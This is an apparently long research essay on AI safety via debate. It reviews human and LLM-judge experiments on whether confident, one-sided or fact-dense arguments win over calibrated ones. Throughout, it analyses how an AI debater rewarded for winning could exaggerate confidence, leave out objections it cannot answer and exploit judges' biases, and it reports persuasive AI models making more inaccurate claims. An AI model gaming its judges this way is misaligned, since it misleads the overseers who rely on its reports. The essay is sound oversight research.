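Later theoretical work has made progress on obfuscation by restricting which arguments debaters may use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has one debater assign probabilities to the other's claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too fragile. In its example, Alice says that most of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption. If she says 66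 do and the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't need to know which ones, because checking ten of the 66 at random would catch a false claim about 96% of the time. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, one false claim could reverse the conclusion and Bob might have to check all 50, so he can reject the argument as too fragile.

For arguments that pass this test, Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that Bob can repeat the process enough times. The number of repetitions needed can grow quickly. If each paper's claim needs breaking down in a similar way, Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching an error in a single run falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and a third level makes it 1 in 64. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it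 uses human judgement only through questions and answers. Fragile arguments therefore remain a problem, and Barnes and Christiano suspect that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

The restriction favours arguments that can survive a few mistakes. This may help people who weigh many considerations, but an argument that rests on one claim also passes, because the opponent knows exactly which claim to attack. An argument fails the restriction if it is a long chain in which every link must hold. The proof also assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly, so it offers no protection if a confident tone sways the judge at that point.

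### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept that debaters have a motive to exaggerate and that some exaggerations are easy to expose. They disagree about how often exposure happens and what judges do afterwards, which leaves several points for experiments to settle:

- Do judges still reward confidence when an opponent can reply? If refutation works, sounding sure should help less in debate than in consultancy.
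- Do judges punish concessions, even when the opponent would have raised the point anyway?
- Does training debaters to win make them bluster more? It should if opponents rarely catch them, and it could do so even while judges' verdicts become more accurate, so experimenters need to measure both.
- Can rules make doubt pay? Debaters might be free to choose a side, agree or concede, or they might earn rewards for accurate probabilities. Such rules would have to reward justified doubt without also rewarding a debater who casts doubt on everything.

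## Do people prefer confident advisers to calibrated ones?

A debate judge is in much the same position as a client choosing between two advisers who know more. Psychologists have run many experiments on this kind of choice. Which adviser people believe depends largely on what they can find out about each one's accuracy.

### Two advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, if the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. The two always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, so they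 were right about the same 18 stocks out of 24.

In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to the Wake Forest University press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also thought the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, estimated that this adviser had called more stocks correctly. Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

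The students may also have had a more defensible reason for choosing the extreme adviser. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75% for every stock and the extreme adviser 90%. The extreme adviser would have been closer to the outcome on the 18 correct calls and further away on the six wrong ones, so a student who counted how often each adviser came closer would choose the extreme one. But under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges, the moderate adviser scores better, averaging −0.81 against −0.94, because the rule heavily penalizes the six confident errors. A student would have had to weigh all 24 predictions together to notice this, and Sah and colleagues point out that the students apparently had no money at stake in the choice.

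### When the client sees the errors

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) and a 2008 follow-up, Tenney and colleagues gave people invented eyewitness testimony. People who knew nothing about a witness's accuracy found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When they learned that the witness had made an error, their preference reversed, because the error did more damage to the confident witness's credibility. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence otherwise.

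Sah and colleagues suspected that the two sets of results differed because errors were easier to notice in the witness experiments. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, gave a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Confident advisers said 95% on average, and unsure ones 30%. Participants could then revise their own estimates, and more accurate estimates improved their chances of a cash prize. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each one.

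Confident advisers got somewhat higher credibility ratings than less confident ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower ratings when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Participants' revised estimates depended on the adviser's accuracy, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants were told whether the adviser had been right, others never found out, and a third group could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, half the reward for a perfect estimate. The table gives each adviser's average influence, where 0 means that participants ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

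| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident adviser | Influence of unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap was not statistically significant when feedback was free, but it was in the other two conditions. People also checked confident advisers less. Of those who could buy feedback, 53% of people with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. Confidence had a large effect on people who didn't buy feedback and no effect on those who did, but people chose whether to buy it, so other differences between the groups could explain this. For debate design, the drop in checking is probably the more worrying result, because unjustified confidence can make people less likely to discover that it is unjustified.

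These experiments show that people can learn to distrust a confident adviser who is always wrong. A judge often has the harder task of adjusting the claims of an adviser who is usually right but exaggerates. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, illustrate this with two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on a maths test. After the test, Anna was certain she had got everything right, while Emma guessed she had scored 60%. Now Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. If we correct for their past errors, Anna's chance is about 60% and Emma's about 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

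Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people make this adjustment. Their 60 participants watched two advisers guess, 120 times, which side of a screen showed a certain kind of alien, and saw the right answer each time. Participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures. They were shown only each adviser's answer and confidence, and the two answers always conflicted. This is close to a debate judge's position, except that the advisers gave no arguments.

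Participants did not make the predicted adjustment, though calibration had some effect, since more confident advisers had more influence only if they were also calibrated. Participants' own confidence followed that of the adviser they had chosen, and the other adviser's confidence did not affect it. In the earlier example of two debaters who both claim 95%, the judge averaged the claims and returned to 50%. A judge who behaved like these participants could end up nearly certain, even though an equally sure expert had said the opposite. The sample was small, and arguments might change the result, but the finding is a reason to doubt that opposing exaggerations cancel out.

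### When hedged advice is more persuasive

"I'm not sure" and "there's a 70% chance of rain" both express uncertainty, but the first is about the speaker and the second is about the weather. People may dislike an adviser who seems unsure without disliking advice that says an outcome is uncertain.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested the second kind of uncertainty in 12 experiments with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports matches. Participants first made their own forecast and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For example, some saw only the model's best prediction, a total of 45 points, while others also saw that it gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, participants then chose which forecast would determine their bonus.

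In all but one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant. In the ten sports experiments, the gain was about three percentage points and didn't depend on how wide the range was or whether participants had seen the adviser's past results. Gaertig and Simmons had also found, in experiments from 2018, that people may think better of advisers whose forecasts express uncertainty this way.

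This is good evidence that people don't always punish an honest statement of uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they prefer calibrated advisers to overconfident ones. Participants weighed the hedged forecast against their own guess, and nobody offered them a second forecast with a falsely narrow range. The effect also didn't depend on the quality of the advice, some of which was random. A range can therefore make bad advice more persuasive, and a debater rewarded for winning could use one that way.

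Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reactions to confidence also depend on the listener. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed predictable. This gives some support to Irving and Askell's hope of selecting better judges. The paper also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied, even when this lowered their average confidence. This suggests that a debater might benefit from sounding sure of some claims and doubtful of others, even if the doubts are misplaced.

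Following a confident speaker can be sensible. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but couldn't show each other the pictures, and each partner's earnings depended on both partners' choices. In a pilot study, people with a good picture picked the right face 73% of the time, and their confidence averaged 71% when they did. People with a poor picture nearly always picked a wrong face, and their confidence averaged only 38%. Expressed confidence was therefore a fair guide to who had the better evidence.

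In the main experiments, the partner with the better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. The effect was much larger when Pulford and colleagues replaced faces with geometric shapes. It was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, so removing tone of voice from a debate is not enough to remove it. The better-informed partner also tended to suggest an answer first, which may have been persuasive too. Michael and colleagues remove the advantage of going first by having debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's.

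Pulford and colleagues limit the confidence heuristic to people with common interests. They think a customer is unlikely to believe a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car will last five more years, because the dealer obviously wants to sell it. A debater with an assigned side is much more like the dealer than like someone who shares the listener's interests. Pulford and colleagues also expect confidence to matter most where reasons are hard to put into words, such as when judging whether two faces look alike. On a question with a provable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others without sounding very sure. If they are right, a judge who remembers the debaters' incentives and asks for reasons should be fairly hard to sway with confidence alone.

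### What competition does to advisers

Experiments in which people sell advice give less reason to expect the judge to be sceptical. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up markets in which some participants sold advice to others. Overconfidence helped sellers sell their advice. They were overconfident even when each had a single customer to themselves, and competition made them more so, including in an experiment where sellers varied in quality.

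*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a report reposted by Crossing Wall Street, describes Moore's version of the weight-guessing game. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before paying, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers decided only whether to buy from a single adviser. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

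Applied directly to AI, this would suggest that debate encourages more bluster than consultancy, because debaters compete and a consultant does not. Defenders of debate expect the opposite. But the sellers in this market competed on confidence alone. They couldn't criticise each other's estimates, though rebuttals are supposed to be what makes debate work, and buyers had to choose before seeing the advice. The result does show that a few visible mistakes may not be enough to stop advisers from expressing more and more confidence.

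*Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2022) tested whether advisers would stop exaggerating if clients punished them for it. In the first experiment, 216 online workers predicted whether each of ten stocks would end above a certain price, and rated their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%. Half acted as advisers, who earned a raffle ticket each time a client paid to see their prediction. The rest made the same predictions in private. A program simulated the clients, based on the choices of 101 real people.

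On the first stock, the program favoured confident advisers. After that, an adviser's confidence in their last prediction affected sales only if that prediction had been wrong, in which case each extra percentage point of confidence reduced the odds of a sale by 5%. After a wrong prediction, an adviser who had said 90% would therefore have about 36% of the odds of one who had said 70%.

Participants were overconfident overall, averaging 81% confidence but 53% accuracy. Advisers were more overconfident than people predicting in private, and the gap remained on the last stock. The private group became somewhat less overconfident after an error, while advisers did not, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

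Van Zant then tested whether advisers believed their own exaggerations. In a second experiment, 362 people gave confidence levels as advisers and then again in private, where they earned points under a version of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Some gave the chance that "I can accurately tell you" whether the stock would rise above the price, while others gave the chance that the stock would do so. Only people who made the statement about themselves claimed significantly more confidence as advisers than they later reported in private. So at least part of the exaggeration was deliberate, and it came from wanting to look competent. People were still overconfident in private, even under the scoring rule.

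These advisers are probably the closest human equivalent of a debater rewarded for winning, since their pay depended on whether a client chose them. But they had only ten rounds of noisy feedback to learn from, and perhaps a lifetime's habit of self-promotion to overcome. Van Zant acknowledges that advisers might become more modest with much more feedback and more consistent punishment. AI training can supply plenty of both, so a trained debater should adapt to what its judges reward more closely than these advisers did.

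### When the adviser is an AI system

People also respond to how sure an AI system sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied less on hedged answers, but in all the languages tested they relied on confident wording often enough to risk accepting many wrong answers. Among the 2024 models in the study, 15% of GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers with strongly confident wording were wrong, compared with 39% for one Llama model and 49% for a smaller Llama model.

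The same speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so a reader has reason to treat them partly as a convention. Similarly, if training taught every debater to write "probably", judges could learn to ignore it. Rathi and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones. A debater may therefore benefit from leaving out doubt, even without saying "certainly".

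A hedge helps the reader only if it appears in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. In another experiment, people saw a confidence score for each recommendation. They accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

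Confidence scores can also mislead when they are wrong. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw an AI's confidence were more likely to follow its wrong advice if it was overconfident, and less likely if its confidence was calibrated. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence, which could improve their calibration if, for example, they had been overconfident and surer than the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect. When the AI was more certain, people's confidence in their decisions was higher by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation of the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence.

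People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence. After each judgment, they learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. In the overconfident version, it typically claimed about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong. Participants initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but only 19% by the last ten trials. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%.

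This is much more encouraging than Stanciu and Fiser's result, but the task was easier. Participants had only one adviser to learn about, and an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. The AI's confidence was also still higher when it was right, so people only had to learn how high it should be before they trusted the answer. When Li and Steyvers reversed the pattern, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern well.

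### What a debate judge gets to see

In these experiments, calibrated advisers fared best against confident ones when people could see the advisers' track records, check claims easily, or see errors as they happened. A typical AI debate provides some of these conditions.

The judge in an AI debate usually knows nothing about the debaters' track records. A developer could compile them, but counting how often a debater was right would be useless if the developer had assigned it the correct answer half the time. The record would have to show whether the debater sounded surer when it was right, and rewarding a debater for winning whichever side it is assigned gives it no incentive to reveal that difference. The developer would also need the true answers, which are missing for the questions on which people most want AI supervision.

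The penalty for checking is often small. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a judge at 50% would make up the penalty for an extra round if that round raised their probability for the correct answer to about 52%. By contrast, Sah and colleagues charged participants who checked an adviser half of what a perfect estimate could earn. A debate opponent also does some of the checking unprompted, which helps because people were less inclined to check advisers who sounded sure. But the experimenters told participants in the weight-guessing experiment whether an adviser was wrong, whereas a debate judge hears this from an opponent who would say so even if it were false.

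Debate works best on errors that judges can see for themselves, such as a misleading quotation or a contradiction. Tenney and colleagues' results suggest that such an error should hurt a debater more if the debater had sounded certain. Overconfidence in a correct answer produces no such error, and it may look like better judgement, as it did for 18 of the 24 stocks in Price and Stone's study.

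## Do one-sided or single-reason arguments persuade more than many-sided ones?

Foxes differ from hedgehogs in what they say as well as how sure they sound. They raise points against their own conclusion and tend to give several reasons where a hedgehog gives one. Whether these habits make them less persuasive depends on how they handle the opposing points and how strong the extra reasons are.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

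Persuasion researchers divide two-sided messages into refutational ones, which raise an opposing point and argue against it, and nonrefutational ones, which mention the point without answering it. In the ship example, a debater arguing for fuel could admit that the locked radio room is odd and move on, which would be nonrefutational. Quoting a line showing that the captain locks the room every night would make the message refutational.

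On average, two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, and less if they mention those arguments without answering them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) gives the averages from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis. Compared with one-sided messages, refutational messages had a correlation with persuasion of 0.08 across 42 studies, and nonrefutational messages had a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, a refutational message persuades about 54% of its readers and a one-sided message 46%. In the nonrefutational comparison, the two-sided message persuades about 47.5% and the one-sided message 52.5%.

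The ordering seems solid. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) tested an earlier meta-analysis with an experiment using 17 messages and found the same order. Allen's meta-analysis a year later also found it. But the differences are small, and effects this small often change direction from one message to the next. Someone writing a single speech could reasonably ignore them, though a training process that runs many thousands of debates could still be affected by them.

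There is little support for the earlier suggestion that a concession might earn enough trust to make up for weakening the argument. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found that refuting objections made a message more credible, but that merely mentioning them made no significant difference. Token objections don't seem to help either. In experiments described in the British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides*, people whose attitudes rested on moral conviction were usually less open to opposing views. A two-sided message removed that difference, but it had no such advantage when its only points for the other side were feeble, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises.

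So raising objections seems to make a many-sided arguer less persuasive if it leaves them unanswered, but not if it answers them. This is a problem for calibration, because the objections an arguer can't answer are often the ones that should lower its confidence from 95% to 70%. A debater that follows the persuasion research would raise every objection it can answer and omit the rest, so its argument would look balanced but overstate the case.

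Most of these studies tested a message that nobody replied to, so a reader of the one-sided version might never have thought of the objection. In a debate, the judge will probably hear about the radio room from the opponent anyway, so admitting it should hurt the debater's case less, and ignoring it should hurt more. The meta-analyses can't show how much less admitting it would hurt.

O'Keefe's review also gives debaters a reason to be explicit and specific. Messages persuaded more when they stated their conclusion outright rather than leaving it implicit, and when that conclusion was specific rather than general, with correlations of about 0.10 each. Spelling out the supporting argument more fully had a correlation of about 0.14 with persuasion, even though it gives critics more to attack. These findings don't favour overclaiming, since "about 70% likely, for these two reasons" is as explicit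 as "certainly".

### What winning arguers do with the other side's points

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 public debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. In each debate, teams of two or three experts argued for or against a motion. The audience voted before and after, and the team that gained more support won.

Zhang and colleagues identified each team's talking points by finding the words that most distinguished its opening speeches from the other team's. They also looked for new words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team used at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. Winners also moved away from their own opening talking points slightly more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

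Winners mostly did not concede these points. In a sample of 50, annotators found that the other team challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven (most of the rest were not real discussion points). In a debate over whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one side said that young people had an advantage as digital natives. The other side replied that members of the previous generation had founded the companies that made them so. That side won, gaining 20 percentage points to its opponents' five.

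Measures of this kind predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, while the number of words each side spoke did no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that the best strategy is to repeat one thesis and ignore the other side. It doesn't prove that engaging with the other side wins debates, because a team with the better case may find more to attack.

Written arguments give a weaker hint about hedging. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan and colleagues (2016) paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words, giving 3,456 pairs for the main analysis. The successful arguments contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case".

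The winning replies were also longer, which gave them more room for hedges. Predicting the winner from length alone was right in 60% of pairs of opening replies. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the difference in hedges was no longer significant. They warn that cutting a text can also remove the part that mattered, so the hedges may still have helped. The safest conclusion is that hedges didn't stop long replies from winning, at least among readers who had volunteered to have their minds changed.

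### When an extra reason weakens a case

If two independent reasons support the same answer, adding the weaker one should never lower a judge's confidence. Suppose one reason multiplies the odds of an answer by 9 and another multiplies them by 1.2. A judge who starts at even odds should be 90% confident after hearing the first reason and about 92% confident after hearing both.

People often respond to several reasons as if they were averaging them. A judge who rated a strong reason at 90% and a weak one at 55%, then averaged the two, would arrive at about 72%. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions about someone when irrelevant details accompanied the informative ones.

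Averaging would especially hurt an arguer whose case consists of many weak reasons. The five weak reasons in the earlier example should together move a judge from 50% to 71%, but a judge who averages them stays at 55% and would prefer an opponent with a single reason worth 60%. To win over such a judge, a debater should leave out its weak reasons, even though accurate forecasting requires counting them.

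### When more facts persuade

Experiments with AI persuaders seem to suggest the opposite. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

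Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift. *Just the Facts* (2026) found a similar pattern when an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect clearly shrank only when the AI had to argue without evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

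In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had paid time to prepare. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had come back for coaching.

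The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. Confident wording did not explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also used fewer hedges.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Their claims may have been better chosen. Coaching also led the debaters to make 54% more claims without a significant gain in persuasion, but this is weaker evidence. The increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

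These findings are compatible with the dilution effect, because the models chose facts that supported their case, whereas dilution comes from weak or irrelevant material. More facts also make it more likely that each listener will hear one that matters to them. On ChangeMyView, posts that attracted more challengers were more likely to end in a changed mind. But when several challengers joined the same line of argument, they did worse than a single challenger, even with the same number of replies. This fits the idea that variety helps more than numbers, although weak opening replies may simply attract more people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention another possibility, that people treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

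The extra facts came with lower accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Fact-checking rated 62% of its claims accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. That is nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about two at most.

The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

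A debate opponent could point out some of those errors, which nobody did for the participants here. But it would need room, because refuting a false statistic stated in a few words can take a paragraph. Length limits help. Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words per turn leaves space for a few claims, so a debater has to pick its best ones.

Density also differs from balance, because all 25 claims in such a conversation can support the same side. Giving several strong reasons doesn't seem to make a fox less persuasive, but a hedgehog can do it just as well.

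### Split court decisions and AI judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how AI judges respond to competing legal arguments. It used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in every case, which Suttle and Lillis took to mean that competent experts could reasonably disagree.

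Four AI models of differing skill, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 submissions in total. For each trial, the researchers drew one submission for each side, always from different advocates, and asked 20 judges (different models, or the same model with different reasoning settings) which side should win. Neither side could reply to the other.

Each advocate appeared on both sides at random, so a judge unaffected by advocacy would have picked each one about half the time. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

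Suttle and Lillis then examined what made submissions win. They defined a discrete argument as "a freestanding point which directly supports the overall position" and asked two research assistants to count them in 50 submissions. The assistants gave the same count for only one submission, because one of them consistently grouped points that the other counted separately. Suttle chose between the two counts in each case, and an AI model then labelled the whole collection. The model's counts had a correlation of only 0.55 with the chosen ones, so it is hard to measure with this data whether the number of arguments affects winning.

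With 15 of the 20 judges, the side that made more arguments won more often than not. The difference was statistically significant for eight judges, and they disagreed about which was better:

| AI judge | How often the side with more arguments won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, less reasoning | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 54% |
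| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 59% |

The judges that favoured fewer arguments were all large commercial models, and those that favoured more were mostly small or open ones. This is weak evidence that better judges are less swayed by long lists, because a second analysis, which used the number of arguments to predict success, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, another large commercial model, favoured more. Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared to favour fewer, was also one of the advocates and made the fewest arguments per submission, an average of 3.5 against Claude's 4.3. It may partly have been favouring its own writing.

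The variety of arguments mattered even less than their number. Suttle and Lillis sorted arguments by whether they appealed to the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, or precedent. Submissions that mixed these types did slightly better than expected by chance with 15 judges, but the difference was significant for only three, and with those three they won only 2% to 4% more often than expected.

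The type of the main argument made a larger difference. Submissions that relied mainly on the law's purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than those that relied mainly on its text. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may argue from purpose when they have no better argument, in which case their weak position would explain the losses. The labels were also rough, since the AI model matched the chosen label for the main argument only half the time.

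All of this concerns how many reasons an advocate gives for its own side. Suttle and Lillis did not measure whether advocates conceded or answered opposing points, so their results can't show whether AI judges respond badly to unanswered concessions, as people do. If the judges' preferences for longer or shorter lists are real, a debater trained against one of the Qwen models would learn to add reasons, and one trained against Gemini 3 Pro would learn to drop them, regardless of how many good reasons there were.

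## Do AI judges favour assertive wording?

AI judges may respond to how a debater words its arguments as well as to how many it gives.

Researchers have found three weaknesses in AI judges that are easy to confuse. Some judges mark down answers that contain hedge words, some accept an answer more readily when it comes with a plausible explanation, and some accept false claims because they don't check them. Only the first weakness rewards a debater specifically for sounding sure, since a judge with either of the others could also accept a falsehood stated tentatively.

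### Adding doubt to a correct answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, using a benchmark they called EMBER. They took answers known to be correct or incorrect and had GPT-4o make two more versions of each, one with an added phrase of certainty ("I am confident") and one with an added phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure"), without changing the content. People then checked the results.

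In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and said whether the model's answer was correct. Doubtful wording made judges reject more correct answers, even though they only had to compare the two answers. Of the correct answers written by GPT-4, the small model Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of the plain versions, 90% of the confident ones and only 48% of the doubtful ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 93%, 91% and 74%. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with added phrases of confidence or doubt. But their breakdown by dataset shows that it also accepted fewer doubtful answers than plain ones (about 89% against 92%), so their summary table probably swaps two columns.

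In the other task, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference answer. The table shows, for two of the five judges, how often each chose the correct response.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Doubtful | 94% | 96% |
| Confident | Doubtful | 89% | 95% |
| Plain | Plain | 77% | 93% |
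| Confident | Plain | 67% | 91% |
| Doubtful | Confident | 52% | 90% |
| Doubtful | Plain | 47% | 88% |

Doubt lowered a correct response's chances of being chosen the most, but both judges also chose it less often when it said it was certain than when it was worded plainly. Some of the confident versions were badly written, which may be part of the reason. One says that five seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. About 15% of the doubtful phrases were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I don't know", and a judge could reasonably take a response that begins this way as declining to answer, not just expressing doubt.

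Expressions of doubt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by only five percentage points when one response was clearly wrong, but the effect can be much larger when the responses are closer in quality. When Llama-3-70B compared unedited responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 59% of the time. That fell to 23% after Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses. Warning judges that such phrases might be deceptive, or asking them to reason step by step, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

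The researchers also had nine people judge 100 answers from the first task, in three groups that each saw one version. They were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and the confident versions and 87.0% accurate on the doubtful one. The comparison is small, but it suggests that people can ignore hedges when they have the correct answer in front of them. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which people preferred confident advisers, because those people, like debate judges, had no answer key.

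EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so a current judge might show much less of this bias. The data is public, so rerunning the test would be easy. The closest recent evidence comes from reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings in RLHF.

### Where the bias against doubt comes from

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". A reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models instead ranked the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average.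 Four of the five were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, so the problem is not limited to outdated models.

The bias probably starts with the people who supply the ratings. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced overconfidence in chatbots to RLHF and found that the human preference data was biased against expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found a similar bias in reward models by attaching different confidence ratings to answers. Chatbots trained on such rewards may keep the bias when they act as judges, but Fein and colleagues did not test this.

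The raters' preference may be reasonable. They choose the response they like better, and someone who wants an answer may find "I'm not sure" less useful. Hedges can also indicate that an answer is less likely to be correct. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 with various prompts, many of which asked for a level of certainty, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind, knows that exactly one is right and can't check either. If these rates apply independently, the confident answer will be right about 71% of the time.

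This habit fails when the speaker chooses words to win, as a debater with an assigned side does. EMBER's phrases were also uninformative, because the researchers added them whether or not the answer was right.

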